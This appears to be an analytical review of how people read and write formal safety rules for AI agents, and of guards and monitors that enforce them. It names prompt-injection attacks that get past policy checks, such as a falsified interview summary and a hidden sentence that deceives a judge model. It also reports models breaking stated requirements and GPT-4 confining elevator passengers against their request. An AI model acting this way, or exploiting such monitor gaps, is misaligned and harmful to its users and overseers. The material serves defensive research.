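Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that the formula guaranteed a win would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about formulas that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about formulas that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat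 better, but the 13 most familiar with them were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The researchers also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic. None had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), 55 people judged only whether a formula guaranteed that a robot would win, so a guess had a 50% chance of being right. To win, the robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to stationary opponents. Two of the three groups had to support a "yes" with three winning example runs or a "no" with one losing run. For one of these two groups, a program checked that each run obeyed the formula.

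| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Making example runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Making example runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although groups of about 15 people were too small to rule out an improvement of 10 percentage points. Without feedback, 34% of the example runs broke the formula they were meant to obey. Three winning runs are also weak evidence for a formula, because the formula may permit thousands of winning runs and a few losing ones.

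One participant took a more promising approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught. An auditor could similarly imagine an assistant that wants to empty the user's account, and look for a way it could do so without breaking the rules.

### Harms that are missing from the rules

Participants in both games knew exactly what counted as losing, and many still failed to see that a formula allowed it. Someone auditing an assistant's rules has to think of the possible losses herself, which is presumably harder. None of these experiments tested whether people could identify the harms a set of rules left out.

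Lakkaraju and colleagues could have run such a test, because their learned rule list had no rule for either of two rare blood cancers, but they asked students about the diseases that the rules did describe. *How do I fool you?* (2019) comes somewhat closer. It showed that misleading explanations of a black-box model can manipulate the trust of experts in the field. This suggests that expertise doesn't reliably protect readers from a misleading explanation, but trusting a model too much is different from failing to name a harm that its rules omit.

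A direct experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could delete the payroll rule from an otherwise adequate set, ask auditors what is missing, and count how many notice. They could then repeat the test with a longer set of rules, or give some auditors a checklist of harms.

A small rule language could help auditors, who can more easily notice that the payroll file is missing from ten rules than from a thousand. But it could also hinder them, because if the vocabulary has no predicate for the recipient of an email, nothing in the rules will remind them that recipients matter.

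### Training, translation, examples and machine checks

Some misreadings seem easy to correct. Beginners often thought that "next next next red" required red at all of the next three steps, when it requires red only at the third. Greenman and colleagues had found little sign of this mistake among students who had been taught more. After one lecture, the beginners' error rate for describing formulas fell from 48% to 39%, although the second test was harder. But people connected with the symposium still made mistakes in a third of the formulas they wrote. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) build training around the recorded mistakes, for example by contrasting the two readings of what happens to *x* when "*x* until *y*" ends.

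Translating formulas into English may not help people read them more accurately. Siu and colleagues showed each formula as symbols, as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. A translation still leaves the reader to work out which plans the formula permits.

Familiar operator names can also mislead people. Greenman and colleagues' second group of students used a language that called the *next* operator "after". Some students put it between two conditions, as in "red after not red", because English uses the word that way. The software accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning. The researchers later renamed the operator "next_state", which seemed to help.

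A user could judge runs instead of reading formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a learner that asks a person to label runs and, when she can, to answer questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that is inconsistent with it. To choose between "transfer → once approved" and the same formula with "always" in front, such a learner could show her a run in which the assistant reads an invoice and then makes an unapproved transfer. If every label halved the number of candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million formulas to one.

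This method helps only with differences that the grammar and vocabulary can express. If no candidate rule can distinguish approved transfers from unapproved ones, the learner has no reason to query both. The user may label one transfer and never find out that the resulting rule treats the other the same way.

Computers are better suited than people to searching for a run that obeys a rule and still causes harm. In the two games, a program could have done the participants' task, because the researchers had defined winning precisely. For the assistant, someone would first have to write the harm as a formula, and people make the most mistakes when writing formulas. If that person forgets "always" in both the rule and the description of the harm, the check may pass the faulty rule.

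Software can also check rules for the mistakes that Greenman and colleagues catalogued. When a rule lacks "always", for example, it could ask the user whether the rule should cover only the first step. But a checker can't find a leak to an outsider if its model of the assistant doesn't record who receives each email.

### Whether richer languages are harder to read

Expressive power alone does not seem to explain how well people understand rules. Rule lists and decision sets are about equally expressive, but the students who read decision sets did far better. LTL is more expressive than rule lists, but it was not harder at every task in these studies. The 2024 students of temporal logic got only 3% of their matching questions wrong, while the students with rule lists got 18% of their true-or-false questions wrong. These comparisons involve different people and different questions, so they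 are weak evidence about the languages. A better experiment would give similar readers the same harms in several languages and ask the same questions about each.

The evidence on length and nesting is limited too. Lage et al., Siu et al., Hurley et al. and Bin Rawshan et al. all found no significant effect of complexity on accuracy, but they varied complexity over narrow ranges: decision sets of 2 to 10 lines, trees with two or three levels, and formulas of 17 to 49 symbols in one experiment and 43 to 97 in the other. A policy with hundreds of rules could be much harder to read. Four of Hurley et al.'s participants complained about nested operators, although the formulas' measured depth didn't predict mistakes.

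Readers make many of their mistakes where a verdict depends on something other than the words they are looking at. They have to remember the earlier rules in a rule list, keep track of the step to which each part of a temporal formula applies, and look up the definition of a named concept. This pattern fits the results better than expressive power does, though nobody has tested it directly.

If it is right, a simpler grammar may only move the difficulty from reading the rule to checking the code behind it. Almost anyone can read the rule "block a transfer unless an approval is in force". But if the code that tracks approvals ignores withdrawn ones, an auditor can read the rule correctly and still pass a system that makes forbidden transfers.

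## How many real safety requirements fit, and what happens to the rest

The rule "block a transfer unless an approval is in force" needs only one "and" if a predicate already records the approval. If most real requirements are like this, designers don't need the richer grammars. Across studies, researchers report that between 74% and 100% of written requirements fit a small grammar. But these figures depend on who wrote the requirements, and on whether a rule that fits the grammar still means what its author intended.

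### Eight patterns for 555 specifications

An early count comes from software verification. In 1999, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields from communication protocols to databases and avionics. They compared the specifications with eight patterns:

- *Absence*: an event never happens.
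- *Existence*: an event happens.
- *Bounded existence*: an event happens a given number of times, or at least or at most that often.
- *Universality*: a condition holds throughout.
- *Precedence*: one event happens only after another.
- *Response*: whenever one event happens, another follows.
- *Chain precedence* and *chain response*: the same two patterns for sequences of events.

Each pattern applies to a part of the run, called its *scope*: the whole run, the part before or after some event, the part between two events, or the part from one event until another that may never happen. The patterns covered 92% of the specifications. They also cover several requirements for the email assistant. For example, "No transfers from the moment the user withdraws her approval until she renews it" is an absence pattern.

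A small set of patterns can still produce large formulas. One specification allows an elevator to arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. The LTL formula that Dwyer and colleagues give for this contains five nested *until* operators, so a designer who limits nesting to keep formulas readable might exclude it.

The eight patterns cannot express lengths of time. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a review of restricted forms of English for writing requirements, describes templates by Konrad and Cheng that keep the scopes and add categories for duration, periodic events and real-time order.

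### Policies for an airline, a car and a clinic

The most detailed count for AI agents is in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which first reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents. In 61% of them, the agent receives no safety requirements. In another 24%, it receives only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with no definition of the word. So 85% of the benchmarks include no requirement that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions.

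They then went through the individual requirements for three agents and asked whether ordinary program code could enforce each one:

| Benchmark | Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 51 | 42 |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 |
| MedAgentBench | Assistant for medical records | 57 | 34 |

Code can enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Simple methods are enough for 88 of the 93. The most common is to check a tool call's arguments before running it, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other simple methods reject output in the wrong format, show the user a fixed confirmation request, or display a prewritten message. The other five requirements need temporal logic or *information-flow tracking*, which records where data came from and where it may go.

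However, the small number of temporal requirements partly reflects what the airline's databases already store. For example, an agent can't cancel a flight after the customer has flown part of it. This rule concerns the past, but code can enforce it with a single lookup because the reservation system records which flights have departed. If the system stored only a list of earlier events, the rule would need an operator such as *once*.

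When the requirements were only in its instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% of the airline tasks, 21% of the car tasks and 23% of the ordinary medical tasks. Newer models probably break fewer. The simple checks made such violations impossible. With them, the agent's success rate rose from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks, from 59% to 72% on the car tasks and from 59% to 67% on the medical tasks, although the airline increase was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped the agent find a permitted way to finish the task.

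### Operators or predicates?

Four themes recur among the 33 requirements that code could not enforce. Adding a missing operator would require a richer grammar, while adding a missing predicate would require a larger vocabulary.

Some requirements concern style. For example, the medical assistant has to remain neutral and avoid offering medical judgment. The neutrality rule would be "always neutral", which is about as simple as a temporal rule can be, but there is no predicate for whether a message is neutral.

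Other requirements forbid invented information. The airline's agent, for example, may state only what it has learned from the user or the tools. Checking this means comparing a statement with earlier steps, which *once* and registers make possible for amounts or flight numbers. But if the agent tells a customer that "delays like this are unusual", someone has to decide whether anything the agent read supports that claim. Operators for time or storage can't decide this, so what's mainly missing is again a predicate.

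A third group requires the agent to follow steps in order. For example, when it books a flight, it must obtain the user's details before it asks about the trip. Temporal logic, which the researchers already allowed, can express order, but the agent asks its questions in free text, so the record has no reliable predicate for "asks about the trip". The researchers suggest giving each stage to a separate agent. Each handover would then be an event that a rule could mention.

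The last group depends on common sense. One example from the airline's policy is "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". The missing predicate is "explicitly asks", and people may disagree about what counts as explicitly asking, as they do about what counts as "private".

Hong and colleagues propose a more precise substitute for that rule, which blocks the compensation tools until the user's response exactly matches the word "compensation". The substitute is enforceable, but if the original rule defines the harm, it blocks some harmless actions and allows some harmful ones. A customer who writes "I want my money back for the delay" has asked for compensation but won't get it, and the agent can still offer compensation in words because the substitute blocks only the tools.

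### Fifteen policies and a late approval

A rule can also fit a grammar because its author unknowingly changed its meaning. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks an agent's workflow before anyone runs it. Its rule language has seven forms. The first four forbid an event, require one event to follow another, require it to follow within a given number of steps, or require several events to happen in order. The fifth is *until*, and the last two join rules with "and" or "or". The researchers wrote 15 policies for areas such as privacy and software deployment, and all 15 fit these forms.

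One policy, traced to an industry standard on managing software changes, requires approval for deployments. The rule for it is "deploy → eventually approve". Someone who requires approval normally wants it before the deployment, but a run that deploys first and gets approval later satisfies this rule.

The tool's own reading of the rule is weaker still. A monitor can't tell from an unfinished run that an approval will never come, so the tool turns the rule into an automaton that reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before an approval. This automaton gives the following verdicts:

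| Run | Automaton's verdict | Did an approval come before the first deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| approve, deploy | Allowed | Yes |
| deploy, approve | Allowed | No |
| deploy | Allowed | No |
| deploy, deploy, approve | Violation | No |
| approve, deploy, deploy | Violation | Yes |

A single deployment that nobody approves therefore passes. The last run breaks the rule even if the approval was meant to cover both deployments. The policy "draft, then review, then send" seems to have the same gap. As the paper describes this form of rule, only a second draft can break it, so an agent complies even if it drafts one email and sends it without review.

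The formula "(not deploy) until approve" would describe the intended order, but the language allows "not" only to forbid an event altogether. As with stored approvals, a designer could get around this restriction by adding a predicate, in this case a tag such as "other" on every event except deployments. Any deployment before the first approval then violates the rule "other until approve".

Xavier and colleagues report that none of their policies needed past-time operators. That is true of the formulas they wrote, but the requirement behind this formula needs either such an operator or a version of *until* that can express it. You can't find this kind of mismatch by counting formulas, so someone has to compare each formula with the original requirement, preferably by trying short runs like those in the table.

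### Which requirements get counted

People tend to write down requirements that their language can express. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that in their study, "requirements that did not fit the grammar were unlikely to be proposed". They also chose the policies so that each of the seven forms appeared at least once.

Suppose the user has 100 worries about her assistant. She can turn 40 of them into precise rules, and 30 of those rules fit a small grammar. A study of her written rules would report that the grammar covers 75% of them, although it covers only 30% of her worries.

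Dwyer and colleagues collected their specifications from verification papers, from researchers who built or used verification tools, and from students in Dwyer's course. Almost all the specifications were therefore written for a tool that accepted only certain formulas. Dwyer and colleagues also updated their patterns to fit examples from the survey, so the updated set looks better on those examples than it might on new ones.

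*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) shows how much coverage figures depend on the method of counting. The researchers found 66 mission requirements that their patterns didn't cover, and used them to design new patterns. In a separate check of existing formulas, they set aside simple statements about a system's initial state, and 224 of the remaining formulas matched no pattern. But 69 of those 224 could be rewritten with the patterns, so whether they count as covered depends on how much rewriting is allowed.

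Selection also affects the 74% for AI agents, which describes three policies with checkable requirements, while most of the benchmarks have none. Researchers wrote the airline and car policies, and code can enforce 59 of those 69 requirements, or 86%, without temporal logic or information-flow tracking. For the medical assistant, the share is only 60%, and all five requirements that need either method are in its policy. Language models wrote that policy, partly through an automated hazard analysis, which derives requirements from what could go wrong. This is some evidence that a systematic search for harms finds more requirements that simple rules can't express, but the difference could also come from the medical setting or from how the models write.

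Hong and colleagues first planned to take benchmarks that state no requirements and infer them from the behaviour each one rewards. They gave up because the labels conflicted. In one benchmark for sales assistants, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is worth pursuing given recent discussions. But it is supposed to answer another question that differs by only a few words. A learner could fit both labels only with a rule about the phrasing.

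A better study would first collect harms from incident reports or a hazard analysis, then ask people who don't know the grammar to describe them. A second group would translate the descriptions into rules, and a third would test whether the rules caught the original harms.

### Attacks that no order of steps can exclude

The tests of Sapien come closer to this because they start from what an attacker might want. Tiffany and colleagues' policies ruled out more than 90% of the attacks supplied with the AgentDojo benchmark, but only about 65% of the attacks that Sapien's designers wrote for longer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark.

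Sapien's grammar has the usual regular expression operators, plus one that lets two sequences interleave, so the assistant can work on two tasks at once while keeping the steps of each in order. Conditions on a call's arguments can be any program code.

A policy can also contain a gap that the system fills in later. For example, if the user asks the assistant to do everything on an online to-do list, the first policy permits only fetching the list. A language model then reads the list and writes the rest of the policy, so the system doesn't have to permit every tool in advance. But someone who can edit the list can also influence the policy.

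Of the attacks that remained possible, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of text. In one Toolathlon attack, the user asks the agent to summarise interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The honest and false summaries can use the same tools, in the same order, to write to the same file, so a grammar that expresses more about the order of tool calls can't separate them. The other Toolathlon attacks, and a few of the other AgentDojo attacks, succeeded because the language model wrote a less strict policy than the grammar made possible. The rest of the AgentDojo attacks used reading tools that the policies had left unrestricted.

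### Letting a model decide part of a rule

The usual response to such cases is a *judged predicate*, which a classifier or language model labels true or false, and can get wrong. GAVEL, for example, uses detectors that read a model's activations to identify threats and other behaviour. Sapien instead prompts a language model with a yes-or-no question about particular pieces of text.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise her notes and email the summary to Alice. Program code checks that the assistant has read the notes and that the email is going to Alice's address. The judge receives only the notes and the email, and checks whether the email summarises the notes faithfully. If a sentence hidden in the notes tricks the judge into approving the email, Alice may receive a false summary, but the address check still stops the assistant from sending the notes to a stranger.

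This protection depends on where the judged predicate appears in the rule. In Sapien, a call must pass both the judge and the fixed checks, so a deceived judge can't permit anything the fixed checks forbid. But in the rule "allow a transfer if it is under 100 pounds or a model judges that the user approved it", a deceived judge permits a transfer of any size. A designer can therefore limit the damage by restricting the grammar so that judged predicates can only add conditions to a permission.

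Tiffany and colleagues counted every judgment as a "yes" in their security test, so the shares of attacks ruled out don't depend on the judges. Judges can also block legitimate actions. In one task the user wanted to change a "standing order" for rent, but the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment, and the judge rejected the change.

### Rules wholly in ordinary language

Some systems leave almost the whole condition to a model. In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), each rule has three parts: the name of a tool, a sentence describing an incident, and instructions for repairing the damage. One rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code, and its incident is "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory". After each run, the agent examines its environment and decides whether the sentence is true. If it is, the agent deletes the copy, ends the task and writes a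 new rule to prevent similar incidents.

The new rules can cover different cases from the old ones. The paper's example no longer mentions sensitive files and instead blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into a user's folders. It could therefore block harmless copying, and it would miss a sensitive file that started out in one of the user's own folders.

With rules written by the researchers, the agents detected 96% of incidents when running code, 100% in a simulated home and 94% in a web browser. With rules written by GPT-5, the figures were 85%, 96% and 89%. Some of GPT-5's rules were too specific, like one about a metal fork in a microwave, which doesn't cover other metal objects. Others were too abstract, like "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which could raise alarms about ordinary cooking. A grammar normally helps a learner choose how far to generalise, but when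 the rules are ordinary sentences, that choice depends on the model that writes them.

There were no false alarms in 50 harmless household tasks or 35 harmless browser tasks, although the agent completed only eight of the browser tasks. The researchers wrote their rules after reading the datasets' descriptions of each type of risk, so the tests provide little evidence about harms that nobody had described in advance.

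Different models may also apply the same sentence differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's model spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If there were two possible verdicts, each used half the time, two judges would agree in about 71% of cases. Most disagreements came from different readings of the principles rather than carelessness. In one, the judges differed on whether deliberately giving only part of the information breaks a rule on being factual.

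A single model's reading of a rule can also change. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. After other passengers said that a deadly virus was spreading and nobody was allowed to move around, a couple asked for the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety. When it was later told that time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might do more harm.

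Courts face similar problems, and the paper borrows two of their remedies. One is to rewrite a rule when a panel of models disagrees about it, much as an agency clarifies a vague law. The other is to tell the models how to interpret rules, as legal principles guide judges. Both made the panel's verdicts significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots.

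Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. If the user replaces "private information" with "phone numbers and home addresses", the models will probably agree more often, but they will also agree that the assistant may tell anyone about her doctor's appointment. She needs to check a rewritten rule against cases she has judged herself.

### Principles and preferences

He and colleagues focus on Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. In its second phase, one model writes pairs of responses, and another chooses the response in each pair that better follows a randomly selected principle. These choices become training data, so if the second model misreads a principle, the trained model learns from the misreading.

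A learner could also work in the opposite direction and infer principles from choices. Suppose the user compares pairs of emails and prefers the ones that leave out her medical appointments. A language model could propose principles that might explain her choices, such as "prefer the email that reveals less about health" or "prefer the shorter email". A judge would then apply each principle to new pairs, and the learner would keep the one that best predicted her preferences.

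This procedure tests the principle only in combination with the judge. If another model later applies the same principle, it may choose differently, and the old test results won't describe the new system. In the terms used for formal rules, changing the judge changes what each rule means, and therefore changes the rule language.

Preferences, like other labels, can fit more than one principle. If every email about the user's health in the sample was also longer than its alternative, a principle about health and a principle about length fit equally well. A principle in ordinary language, like a formal rule, also can't separate two emails if the judge doesn't have the fact that distinguishes them.

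### When an exact guard exists

A better judge would reduce these errors, but for some policies no program can remove them all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) analyzes *guards*, programs that read a language model's prompt and output and then block or pass the output. An *exact* guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that if the model can produce every finite string of characters, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine for every string whether the policy forbids it.

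The proof is short:

1. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard.
2. Conversely, suppose there is an exact guard, and we want to know whether the policy forbids some string *w*. We run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until it produces *w*. The search must end, because the model can produce every string.
3. We give *w* and that prompt to the guard. The guard is exact, so its verdict is correct. The search and the guard together are an algorithm that decides the policy.

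If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors. Adding a list of corrections to a guard with only finitely many errors would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. So a guard that never passes a forbidden output must block infinitely many permitted ones.

A list of banned phrases is decidable, and so is any rule in the grammars above if code computes its predicates and the run is finite. The theorem matters for policies about what an output means or does. For example, a policy might forbid the assistant from writing a program that would delete the user's files when run. A program can run any computation first and delete the files only if that computation ends. Checking the policy would therefore require deciding whether any given computation ends, which Turing proved no algorithm can do in every case.

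Amer and colleagues set out several limits to their result. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so an exact guard exists in principle, even if it is just an enormous table. But if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can produce the right guard for every maximum length. Restricting what the model may write can also help. If every program it writes must finish within a number of steps that can be calculated from the program's text, a guard can run each program in a sandbox and see what it does.

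The theorem does not determine how often a guard will be wrong in practice. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set contains more than 99% of the probability, and the same holds for any margin smaller than 1%. A guard that passes only the permitted members of this set never passes a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time. But if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can construct this guard from every such set. A low average error rate also offers little protection if the guard passes some forbidden outputs, because an attacker can search for them.

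It can be easier to control actions than text, as with the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A monitor that can stop every attempt to delete a file enforces a ban on deletions exactly. But it doesn't help when the harm is in the text itself, as with the false interview summary.

The theorem also assumes that the set of forbidden outputs is already defined, but for a word like "private", someone has to define it. The user could define private information as whatever a particular model classifies as private, with the model's random choices fixed. This policy is decidable, and running the model enforces it exactly. But if the model lets the assistant tell the user's sister about the doctor's appointment, that decision is correct by definition, even if the user would never have allowed it.
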